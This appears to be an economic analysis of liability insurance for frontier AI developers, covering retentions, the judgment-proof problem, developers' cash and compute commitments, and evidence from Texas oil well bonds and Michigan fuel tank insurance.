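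A fixed retention gives a company a financial reason to prevent accidents, but not to reduce the part of a loss above the retention. Suppose an automatic shutdown system costs $1 million a year and leaves the chance of an accident at 5%, but cuts the loss from $100 million to $60 million. It reduces expected losses by $2 million a year, as much as the earlier precaution. The table (in millions of dollars) compares three contracts under which the company pays $60 million of a $100 million loss. The insurer can't see either precaution.

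| Contract | Company pays if the loss is 100 | Company pays if the loss is 60 | Company's yearly saving from prevention | Company's yearly saving from shutdown system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed retention of 60 | 60 | 60 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 60% share of every loss | 60 | 36 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| No retention, policy limit of 40 | 60 | 20 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

All three contracts make prevention worth its $1 million cost, but a company with the fixed retention has no reason to buy the shutdown system.

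Fixed retentions still have a good theoretical defence. Holmstrom proves that a deductible alone is the best contract if care affects only the chance of an accident and the insurer is risk-neutral. In that case, the size of the loss gives no information about how careful the customer was, so making the customer pay more for a larger loss would expose it to more risk without making it more careful.

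Parra and Winter show that if care affects only the size of the loss, the best contract pays small losses in full and leaves the customer part of the larger ones, which is nearly the reverse of a deductible. They note that nobody sells such policies, and conclude only that deductibles are relatively inefficient when customers can limit the damage.

A policy limit can also make a company more careful, if the company can pay the losses above it. The developer in the first example of how a loss is divided kept the first $50 million and had $300 million of cover above that. As a loss grows from $50 million to $350 million, the insurer pays the increase, so the developer saves nothing by stopping it. Beyond $350 million the developer pays every further dollar itself, so it has a strong motive to stop the loss growing.

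When many suits are grouped into one claim, the developer pays only one retention, which lowers its bill but also gives it less reason to contain a failure. If each customer's loss carried its own retention, the developer would pay more as the number of victims grew, much as it would under a percentage share.

A small percentage share does little to make a company more careful, because the $1 million precaution is worth its cost to the company only if the company bears more than half of the $100 million loss. A large share doesn't cap the company's loss in dollars, so a company with a 60% share of a $5 billion loss would bear $3 billion. A contract could combine a fixed retention with a share of the losses above it. Holmstrom finds that this can be the best design if care affects both the chance and the size of a loss.

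Sharing the loss can also weaken the legal defence. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, observed that doctors in the United States typically had almost complete malpractice cover, although theory predicts that they would bear part of the loss. Danzon's explanation is partly that an insurer has less reason to fight a claim if the doctor pays some of the damages. An insurer that bears 40% of a judgment gains only 40 cents from each dollar its lawyers save. A self-insured retention puts the developer in charge of the defence, but a developer that has already used up its retention gains nothing by arguing a $300 million claim down to $200 million.

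### Premiums that rise after a claim

A fully insured company may still take care if it expects an accident to raise its later premiums. The $1 million precaution cuts the chance of an accident by two percentage points, so the company takes it if the extra premiums after an accident would total more than $50 million. The threshold is the same as for a retention, but the company pays the extra premiums in instalments.

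An insurer may not be able to charge so much. Parra and Winter show that if insurers already know how risky a customer is, an accident doesn't change the premium, because it was bad luck and a competitor would offer the customer the old price. Premiums rise only if insurers learn something about the customer from the accident. When insurers are unsure which customers are risky, they think worse of a customer that has an accident, so customers take more care to avoid being judged risky.

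Insurers know so little about frontier developers that one serious accident could greatly change their estimates of risk. Suppose an accident raises their estimate of a company's yearly chance of a $100 million loss from 5% to 15%. Full cover against that loss then costs $15 million a year instead of $5 million, so the company pays an extra $50 million over five years.

A company that can pay any judgment doesn't have to accept the increase. If it believes its true risk is still 5%, it can cancel the policy and bear an expected $5 million a year itself. The threat of higher premiums works best on customers that need insurance, such as drivers who must have it by law, and worst on the richest developers. The threat is even weaker for long-tailed risks.

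An accident may also change what insurers think of the technology, not just of the company that had it, and they might then raise every developer's premium. The careless developer would pay only its share of the increase, while careful developers would pay for an accident they couldn't have prevented.

Adjusted premiums do have one advantage over a retention, from which a company learns only that accidents are expensive. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that when premiums are adjusted to a customer's behaviour and claims, the customer learns which safety investments are worthwhile.

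### Conditions of cover

An insurer can also refuse to pay if the company didn't take a precaution that the policy required. The insurer then only has to find out what the company had done after an accident, instead of watching it all year. Shavell notes that this can create the same incentive as a premium linked to care. In the running example, a company with full cover that skips the precaution saves $1 million but faces a 5% chance of paying $100 million itself. That is an expected cost of $5 million, so the company takes the precaution even without a retention.

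Conditions work for precautions that an insurer can describe in advance and verify afterwards. Cyber insurers, for example, often require multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in more than one way. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. But conditions give a company no reason to take precautions that the policy doesn't list, and because AI changes every few months, the list will soon be out of date. A retention rewards any precaution that reduces the company's own payments, including ones the insurer has never heard of.

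A retention also rewards the company for reducing its payments without reducing harm. Trout warns that liability insurers can cut their losses either by preventing accidents or by legal manoeuvring, such as helping customers hide damaging information. A developer that bears the first $50 million of every judgment has the same choice, and deleting the logs may be cheaper than fixing the model. Retentions and policy conditions are substitutes for inducing a particular precaution, but here a condition that requires the developer to keep its logs would make the retention work better.

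An insurer that can't judge how careful a developer is may still be able to measure how much the developer does. Shavell calls this *activity*, as distinct from care. A driver's activity, for example, is the number of miles they drive. Trout expects insurers to base premiums on rough measures such as the scale of a developer's operations and the industries that use its models. Such a premium wouldn't reward better testing, but it would make a developer pay more for releasing a risky model more widely.

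### Why the same retention means less to a larger company

The $50 million threshold doesn't depend on how rich the company is. A solvent start-up and a company with $60 billion in cash both save $1 million a year on average if they cut the annual chance of a $50 million payment by two percentage points. But losing $50 million would be a disaster for many start-ups and might have little effect on the richer company.

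Fear of ruin explains part of the difference. Shavell illustrates risk aversion by assuming that the value a person gets from wealth is the square root of that wealth, so each further dollar matters less. On that assumption, a start-up worth $60 million would take the precaution once its retention reached about $41 million, instead of $50 million. A company worth $60 billion would still need a retention of almost exactly $50 million. Its shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they have little reason to fear a loss of that size.

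This makes it puzzling that large companies buy insurance at all. Parra and Winter suggest that they often buy it more for the insurer's expertise in managing risk than for protection against losses. If so, a rich developer that wanted to be careful might benefit more from an insurer's inspections than from its payouts. Harris and Raviv's result supports this, since a risk-neutral company that bears all of its own losses already has the right incentive to be careful.

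Most of the difference comes from what the two companies have to give up to prevent an accident. A company with a 5% yearly chance of an accident expects to pay 5% of its retention each year, so a $50 million retention gives it reason to spend at most $2.5 million a year on prevention, even if that removed the risk completely. That might pay for most of a start-up's safety work, but it wouldn't pay for much of a delay to a frontier developer's major model.

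A per-claim retention applies to each unrelated accident, so a $50 million retention could still matter a great deal to a large developer whose products often cause losses of that size. It doesn't help with a rare disaster, for which the developer would pay the retention only once.

Suppose delaying a model for a month of further testing would cost a developer $200 million in profit and cut the chance of a $20 billion disaster from 5% to 3%. The delay would reduce expected harm by $400 million, twice its cost. If the developer is insured for losses above its retention and the insurer can't judge the testing, the developer will wait only if its retention is more than $10 billion.

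## How large a loss could developers pay themselves?

A $10 billion retention gives a developer a reason to be careful only if the developer has $10 billion to lose. Several developers now have much more than that. They could pay for damage on the scale of the worst cyberattack so far, but not for damage on the scale of a pandemic. Lenders and cloud companies might also have a claim to some of the money.

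### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, imagines someone with $30,000 who could cause an accident costing $100,000. That person can't lose more than $30,000, and so treats the accident like one that costs $30,000. A company with assets *A* that causes a loss *L* likewise pays *A* or *L*, whichever is smaller. With *x* again as its yearly spending on precautions and *p*(*x*) as the chance of an accident, it expects to pay

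*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*A*, *L*).

If *A* is less than *L*, the company spends on care until −*p*′(*x*)*A* = 1. It is as careful as an insured company with a retention of *A*, but the rest of the loss falls on the victims instead of on an insurer.

Suppose a $50 million precaution lowers the chance of a $100 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points. It reduces the expected loss by $100 million, twice its cost. But a company with only $20 billion at stake would reduce its own expected loss by just $20 million (0.1% of $20 billion), so it declines to spend the $50 million. The precaution would be worthwhile for the company only if it had more than $50 billion at stake.

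| Company's assets | Its gain from the $50 million precaution | Takes it? |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 million | No |
| $20 billion | $20 million | No |
| $60 billion | $60 million | Yes |
| $100 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| $250 billion | $100 million | Yes |

A company with too few assets may also do things it shouldn't do at all. Shavell's example is a power company worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage. An AI developer might expect to earn $600 million from a model that has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the developer should hold the model back. But if the developer has only $20 billion, it expects to pay only $200 million in damages, so it releases the model anyway.

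The problem is milder under negligence, because a company that takes due care owes nothing. Suppose the $50 million precaution cuts the chance of the accident from 0.5% to 0.4%, and a court would find any company that skips it careless. Taking the precaution then removes a 0.5% chance of losing everything the company has, so the company takes it if it has more than $10 billion, instead of $50 billion.

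*On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) finds the opposite, that strict liability produces more care, when precautions cost money instead of effort, as most of an AI developer's do. If an accident bankrupts the developer, the money it spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to its victims, so precautions effectively cost the developer slightly less than their price. The saving is tiny for rare disasters. With a 0.4% chance of an accident, it is about $200,000 on the $50 million precaution.

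Companies with few assets also have less reason to buy insurance. If Shavell's injurer bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. For a developer with $20 billion buying $100 billion of cover, the share would be 80%. Shavell shows that if the law required the developer to buy full cover, the premium would reflect all the harm the company was expected to cause. The developer with the $600 million model would then face a premium of about $1 billion and not release the model. But compulsory cover makes a company take the right precautions only if the insurer can observe them. If the insurer can't, a fully insured company takes no care, whereas an uninsured one would take some to protect its own $20 billion.

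Trout considers this model too simple, because it ignores future profits, the privileges a company loses in bankruptcy, and goals other than money. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for a major accident. That is an intuition about two people, but he is right that future profits matter. The owners of a company worth $1.5 trillion could lose far more than its cash. But once a disaster is large enough to ruin the company, they lose no more money if it kills ten times as many people, so they have no financial reason to prefer the smaller disaster.

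Anthropic's directors could justify buying a precaution that costs the company more than it saves, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. It must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). However, victims can't sue to enforce this duty under Delaware law, and it doesn't entitle them to compensation.

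### What counts as being able to pay

Three measures of a company's wealth can differ greatly. *Cash*, which here includes short-term investments, is money the company could pay out within days or weeks. *Net assets* are the accounting value of everything it owns minus everything it owes, and may include data centres that take months to sell. *Market value* is the total price of its shares, which for an AI developer depends mostly on expectations of future profits.

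A developer can turn its market value into money by selling new shares, but only if investors still want them. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in cash and a business worth $900 billion, and a court orders it to pay $200 billion. If the business is still worth $300 billion after the disaster, the developer can sell a third of it to new investors for $100 billion and pay the victims in full. If the business is worth only $50 billion, nobody will put in the missing $100 billion, because even the whole business would be worth half of what they paid. The victims can then recover at most $150 billion, which is the cash plus the value of the business.

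A disaster caused by AI could easily reduce a developer's value that much. Customers might leave, and a government might order the company to withdraw its models. Investors would probably sell other AI companies' shares too, so the rivals most likely to buy the failed company's business would also be short of money. The failed company's chips could lose much of their resale value if demand for AI fell.

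The assets left after that may be hard to sell. Trout notes that AI start-ups' assets consist largely of algorithms, other intellectual property and their staff's knowledge. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so staff can leave as soon as the company is in trouble.

Accounting figures can also give a misleading picture of what a developer could pay. Anthropic had an accumulated deficit of $132.9 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Of that, $113.2 billion came from revaluing convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treated the increase as a loss although no cash had left the company. Victims benefit when investors exchange their notes for shares, because lenders can claim repayment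 from a bankrupt company, while shareholders are paid only after all creditors.

### Anthropic's cash and its commitments

Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies that held more, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. Anthropic (2026) announced in November that it had received about $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion raised in its IPO, and that existing shareholders who sold stock received the rest. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares.

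These sums add up to about $249 billion, before fees and excluding what Anthropic has earned or spent since June. This total is the best available estimate of what the company could pay soon after a disaster.

Anthropic has promised to spend several times that amount, mostly on computing power. In October the New York Times counted contracts worth up to $807 billion (Muppidi and Hirsch, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, 2026). The amended filing of 10 November gave a total of $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027 (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). About half of the total is due by the end of 2030 (Mint, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*), and much of the rest stretches to 2045. Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175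 billion under contracts that don't fix an amount (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s S-1*).

Some of these contracts are easier to leave than others. From 2027 Anthropic can cancel its lease of computing power from SpaceX with 90 days' notice, but a $110 billion deal with Amazon lasts until 2036. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, most of the roughly $450 billion in cloud agreements can't be cancelled, and Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion whether or not it uses the computers.

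In normal times, revenue would pay most of these bills. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $67 billion at a yearly rate, and its costs were only slightly higher than its revenue. After a disaster, customers could leave, but Anthropic would still owe the payments. With no revenue, the payments due by 2030 would exceed the $249 billion by about $200 billion. Suppliers would probably agree to new terms before that happened, and Anthropic would be unlikely to lose every customer. Still, a $100 billion judgment that Anthropic could pay in 2027 might be more than it could pay in 2031, which matters a great deal for long-tailed risks. Even without a disaster, the company is likely to run through its cash quickly if it can't raise more, according to *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

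### The other developers

OpenAI's position is less clear, because it has postponed its own IPO until 2027 and hasn't published comparable accounts. The figure of roughly $60 billion of investors' money was reported in October 2025, more than a year ago, and OpenAI may have raised or spent a great deal since. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic made a small operating profit.

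Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Alphabet, which owns Google, had more cash than Anthropic at the end of June and had announced plans to raise another $80 billion for its AI expansion. Microsoft and Meta had less cash than Anthropic then, if Understanding AI's ranking is right, but their cash understates how well they could survive a large judgment. In mid-2025 each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Trout. Both also made large profits from businesses other than frontier AI, so Microsoft, for example, could still sell office software if a disaster ruined the market for chatbots.

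SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised about $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to WFTV. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts the figure at $86 billion. That is 15% higher, so it may include the extra shares that banks usually have an option to buy. Investors valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, but the company also has to pay for its rockets and satellites.

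Smaller developers have far less money. In 2025 the French company Mistral had a valuation of about $6 billion and annualised revenue of about $30 million, according to Trout. Imbue, an American start-up, had revenue of less than $10 million. A company of that size could cause damage far exceeding its wealth if it released an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't recall the copies, and most users pay it nothing, so more downloads increase the possible harm without increasing the money available to victims. Victims may also struggle to enforce a judgment against a developer abroad.

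### Trout's $20 billion test

In 2025 Trout asked which developers could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion. The figure was his rough estimate of the most that private insurers could cover for one company, not a forecast of the harm AI would do. The next table compares his answers with the developers' current position.

| Developer | Trout's answer in 2025 | Latest known resources | Could it pay $20 billion now? |
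|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | Yes, almost certainly | Net assets in the hundreds of billions in 2025 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Probably not, unless investors helped | About $249 billion in cash | Yes, with 8% of its cash |
| OpenAI | Unclear | About $60 billion in October 2025 | Probably |
| xAI | More likely than other start-ups | Parent raised at least $75 billion in June 2026 | Yes, if SpaceX pays |
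| Mistral, Imbue | Probably not | No newer figures | Probably not |

Anthropic's finances have changed the most. Trout put its annualised revenue at about $2 billion and its valuation at about $60 billion, and thought a $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt it. The same liability would now equal less than four months of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Trout was more confident about xAI than about other start-ups partly because its owner, Elon Musk, was the richest person in the world, with about $374 billion. Musk could afford to rescue the company but might not have to, because shareholders generally don't owe a company's debts. He could accept the loss of his investment and keep the rest of his money.

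Trout was surprised to conclude that being judgment-proof was not the industry's main problem, since he had earlier argued that it was. For liabilities of $20 billion, the new figures support his conclusion more strongly than the old ones did. They also affect the $50 million precaution against a $100 billion loss, which is worthwhile to a developer only if it has at least $50 billion at stake. With its present cash, Anthropic would have far more than that at stake, and with $60 billion OpenAI would have slightly more.

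### Comparison with past disasters

Twenty billion dollars is more than the worst software failures so far have cost, but far less than a pandemic can cost. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Parametrix, an insurer that specialises in computer outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion.

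| Event | Estimated cost | Compared with Anthropic's $249 billion |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage (large American firms only) | $5.4 billion | 2% |
| NotPetya | About $10 billion | 4% |
| Trout's test | $20 billion | 8% |
| COVID-19 (United States only) | About $16 trillion | 64 times as much |

A developer could therefore pay for the damage from several cyberattacks as costly as NotPetya, assuming courts held it liable. But its full market value, even before the news lowered it, would fall far short of the cost of a pandemic that someone started with its model's help.

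Courts wouldn't order a developer to pay $16 trillion for such a pandemic. About half of Cutler and Summers's total was lost economic output, and purely financial losses are hard to recover under American negligence law. The other half was the value the economists placed on early deaths and poor health. But even 2% of the total would be $320 billion, more than Anthropic has in cash.

In Shavell's model, a company with $249 billion that could cause a $16 trillion loss bears less than two cents of each dollar of harm, so it takes a precaution only if each dollar spent prevents at least $64 of expected harm. Doubling the company's cash would only lower that threshold to $32. The flotation therefore did little to strengthen Anthropic's incentive to prevent the worst accidents, although it made the company able to pay for almost any accident that has happened so far.

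There is no good benchmark for an AI disaster costing between $20 billion and $16 trillion. Developers' ability to pay matters most in this range, because the richest could pay for all of a loss at the lower end but very little of one at the upper end. Competing claims on their money could also make the most difference to victims in this range.

### Who else has a claim on the money

When an American company goes bankrupt, *secured* lenders, who hold a claim over particular assets, are entitled to the value of those assets first. The lawyers and others who run the bankruptcy come next, along with some wages and taxes. People injured by the company's products are usually *unsecured* creditors. They share whatever is left with suppliers, bondholders and everyone else the company owes, in proportion to their claims.

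Suppose a developer has $120 billion of assets and owes its victims $100 billion. Each row of the following table adds one more complication. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the table ignores legal costs.

| Situation | Left for unsecured creditors | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has no other debts | 120 | 100 |
| It owes $40 billion to secured lenders | 80 | 80 |
| Cloud companies also claim $100 billion for broken contracts | 80 | 40 |
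| A parent company that isn't liable also holds half of the remaining assets | 40 | 20 |

Victims who could have recovered everything the developer owes them instead recover a fifth of it, although the corporate group still has $120 billion of assets.

Secured debt is still a minor issue at Anthropic, whose total borrowing was $6.2 billion according to WFTV. But a developer can also use equipment it doesn't own. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a platform for investors in private companies, reports that Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt in June 2026 for a separate company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment could not confirm that the deal had closed. In such a deal, the leasing company would own the chips and its lenders would have first claim on them. People harmed by Anthropic's AI could not seize the chips, even if Anthropic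 depended on them.

The compute contracts could matter much more. A bankrupt company can usually abandon a contract, but the supplier can then claim damages as an unsecured creditor. If a ninth of Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments turned into such claims, they would total $100 billion, as in the third row. The final claims could be smaller, because a cloud company loses less if it rents the computers to someone else, but finding new customers would be harder if the disaster had also reduced demand for computing.

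Subsidiaries reduce the assets that victims can claim, because each company in a group normally owes only its own debts. If xAI caused a disaster while it was a separate subsidiary of SpaceX, the victims could claim xAI's assets. To claim SpaceX's rockets and cash, they would have to show that SpaceX itself had acted wrongly, or persuade a court to *pierce the corporate veil* and hold the parent liable for its subsidiary's debts. Courts rarely do this unless the parent has abused the arrangement, for example by mixing the two companies' money or leaving the subsidiary with almost no assets.

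Shavell sees piercing the veil as one remedy for the judgment-proof problem, because a parent company has a reason to control its subsidiary if its own assets are at risk. A group that expected courts not to pierce the veil would instead have an incentive to put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with little money. AI companies vary in structure. PitchBook (2026) describes Anthropic as a single corporate entity and OpenAI as having restructured into several.

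Victims of a bankrupt company may recover only part of what they are owed, as happened with the Californian electricity company PG&E. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing about $30 billion of potential liabilities for wildfires. Under its reorganisation plan, a trust for the fire victims was to receive $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares. By 2024 the trust was paying about 70% of each approved claim. PG&E's customers could not switch to another electricity company, so its business kept its value and the trust's shares were worth something. An AI developer whose customers could switch to a competitor might have much less to give victims.

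### Setting money aside

The simplest form of self-insurance is an accounting reserve, which records a loss the company expects to pay. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's 2025 accounts included $1.5 billion for its copyright settlement. Authors received their first payments only in November 2026. A reserve reduces reported profit, but the company can still spend the money. If the company goes bankrupt before paying, its other creditors can claim the money too.

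OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money for claims and has discussed creating a captive insurer, according to Investing.com's *Stock market today*, which cites the Financial Times. Investors in AI developers have usually bought shares or convertible notes, as Anthropic's backers did, so the money now belongs to the developer, which can spend it on damages or on chips. Investors don't have to provide more if it runs out.

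A pure captive, which insures only its parent, keeps money for claims separate from the parent's other money. If a developer with $100 billion moves $10 billion into a captive, the two together still have $100 billion, so they can't cover a larger loss the next day than the developer could have covered alone. The captive helps if the developer later spends the other $90 billion, because a regulator limits what the captive can do with its $10 billion.

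A captive can also improve the victims' position in a bankruptcy, because money from a liability policy generally goes to the people the policyholder has injured and not to its other creditors. Take the developer whose victims received $40 billion after secured lenders and cloud companies had made their claims. If it had moved $20 billion into a captive beforehand, the victims would receive that $20 billion first. They would then get about $27 billion of the remaining $60 billion, which they would share with the cloud companies, for a total of about $47 billion. The extra $7 billion comes from the cloud companies, because the captive doesn't increase the group's total assets.

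The captive gets outside money to cover losses only if it buys reinsurance. Reinsurers often deal directly with captives, so a developer might get cover that ordinary insurers won't sell. But reinsurers would have the same worries about extreme losses and would set their own limits.

The separation may also be weaker than it looks. Captives often lend part of their money back to the parent, if the regulator permits it. If the parent then goes bankrupt, the captive becomes one of its creditors, and how much of the loaned money is available to victims depends on what the parent can repay.

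## Has bearing losses made other industries safer?

Nobody has measured how a retention, the part of a loss that the insured company bears itself, affects an AI developer, so the evidence comes from other industries. Oil wells in Texas and fuel tanks in Michigan caused less pollution after the law stopped their owners from leaving the cost to the public. In both states, private insurers priced each owner's risk. The evidence that bearing part of the loss improves safety on its own is weaker, and some companies respond to liability by moving the danger elsewhere.

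### Moving the danger to a smaller company

In 1973 Allied Chemical contracted out production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm owned by two of its former employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and emissions from the plant occasionally stopped traffic nearby. Regulators fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the firm was worth $32 by then and never paid (Alberini and Austin, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, 1999). A court separately fined Allied for its own discharges.

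Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs that many companies were doing the same. They studied risks whose harm appears years later, such as cancer in workers who handled dangerous substances. A company that expects such claims has time to hand the dangerous work to a small firm, which may no longer exist when the workers fall ill. American liability rules for these hazards changed in the early 1970s. Ringleb and Wiggins linked this change to substantial shifts in how many small corporations entered risky industries, using data on new small firms from 1967 to 1980.

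The study counts new firms, not contracts like Allied's, and it doesn't measure whether anyone was hurt. Greater liability could also attract small firms that have no plan to escape it, for instance if it raises prices and so makes room for newcomers. Comparisons between industries are also weak because dangerous industries may differ from safe ones in ways unrelated to liability, as Boomhower (2015) points out in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*.

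Alberini and Austin came closer to measuring harm by comparing toxic spills across American states from 1987 to 1995, while the number of states that held polluters strictly liable for clean-up rose from 27 to 40. States with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, so a simple comparison didn't show that it helped. After allowing for this, Alberini and Austin found that strict liability made spills less severe. That result depends on whether they modelled the states' choices correctly.

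*Accidents Waiting to Happen* also found evidence consistent with companies passing risky work to smaller firms. According to Boomhower, a later version found that strict liability made accidents less likely except among the smallest firms. The abstract of another version suggests that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without necessarily increasing in number.

### Texas oil and gas

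When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it with cement so that it can't pollute groundwater. Plugging costs thousands of dollars, which a small firm can avoid paying by closing down and leaving an *orphan well* for the state to deal with. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied what happened when Texas made it harder for firms to do this.

A law passed in June 2001 required every producer to post a bond. An earlier law had let firms with a clean record pay $100 a year instead. The bond was $2 per foot of well depth, or a flat $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for up to 99 wells and $250,000 for more wells than that. Firms could deposit their own money, but 97% of those with bonds bought them from an insurer.

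The insurer promised to pay the state if the driller didn't, and could then try to recover the money from the driller. This arrangement, called a *surety bond*, gives the state a second source of payment but leaves the loss with the driller. It works like a liability policy with a deductible as large as its limit.

Insurers typically charged 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value a year, but could charge firms with weak finances or a poor safety record more than 10% or 15%. A firm with ten wells and a $25,000 bond would pay $500 a year at 2% and $3,750 at 15%. The higher price was a serious expense for the smallest fifth of Texas producers, whose annual revenue was below about $27,000.

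Firms had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. A firm's renewal month depended on when it had first applied for a licence, so firms couldn't choose it. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that already had to post a bond with similar firms that didn't yet. The table gives the share of firms leaving the industry each year, from the study's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*.

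| Firms by output | Year before | Year of the change | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

In the 2015 version of the study, the firms that left had 42% more rule violations per well than those that stayed. About 22% of the firms that left faced plugging costs of more than twice their annual revenue, compared with 9.5% of those that stayed.

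Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that remained cut their oil and gas output by about 5% once they were bonded. The largest firms' output didn't change. Many wells changed hands instead of closing, and most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

Pollution fell too. Departing firms left about three orphan wells a month afterwards, down from about 16, and violations of water protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that violations fell among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones, as one would expect if only the small firms had been counting on bankruptcy.

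The results for pollution are less certain than those for firms leaving, because they compare the years before and after the law. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well's pressure, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. The bond can hardly explain the whole drop. In the earlier data, the small firms that together produced a fifth of the state's output accounted for about 40% of blowouts, so the total would have fallen by only that much even if those firms had stopped having blowouts.

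The bonds were also tiny compared with the cost of the worst accidents. A firm with ten wells needed a bond of only $25,000, while a blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars. Texas is therefore good evidence that a guarantee can make companies pay a predictable bill, but not that it makes them guard against a disaster. Some of the firms that left might also have been worth keeping, because insurers' running costs and collateral demands made bonds cost more than the risk alone justified.

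Bonds also did not stop owners from passing on their old wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) examined hundreds of thousands of transfers of American wells between 1992 and 2023. Low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value firms, and wells that changed hands were less likely to be plugged. A bond can counter this only if it is large enough to pay for plugging the well. The federal Bureau of Land Management has raised the minimum bond for a company's wells across a state from $25,000 to $500,000, though existing operators have until June 2027 to comply, according to its *Oil and Gas Bonding*.

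### Underground fuel tanks

A steel fuel tank buried under a petrol station eventually rusts and can leak into drinking water. Since the late 1980s, American tank owners have had to show that they can pay for leaks, usually with at least $1 million of cover from an insurer or a state fund. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared the two kinds of cover.

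Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to pay for leaks from fuel tanks. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and a tax on fuel covered most of the cost. The funds could refuse to pay for owners who broke the safety rules, but administrators rarely did, because the leaks would then have kept polluting the water.

By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 2004 one large insurer's basic price was $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 a year by replacing them. In one example, replacing the tanks a year early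 cost the owner about $2,700, which was less than the saving.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because a federal rule required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. Yin and colleagues calculate that Michigan avoided about 3,200 leaks in eight years, which would have cost roughly $400 million to clean up.

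That estimate assumes Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks as Illinois's without the switch. Michigan began with more leaks and older tanks, so it arguably had more to gain from the federal rule. If its rate would have fallen by the same *percentage* as Illinois's, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, for a benefit of $245 million, which is still large but more than a third smaller than the original estimate.

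About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout, and the rest came from sites that closed. Michigan's sites were no more likely to close than Illinois's, but those that closed had been more likely to leak. Owners might have hidden more leaks once their premiums depended on their record. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because the fine for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day and regulators tested the ground whenever an owner removed a tank. A more basic weakness is that only one state switched, so anything else that changed in Michigan at that time could have affected the result. Nine more states later closed their funds to new claims, and Yin and colleagues called for studies of those states to check their findings.

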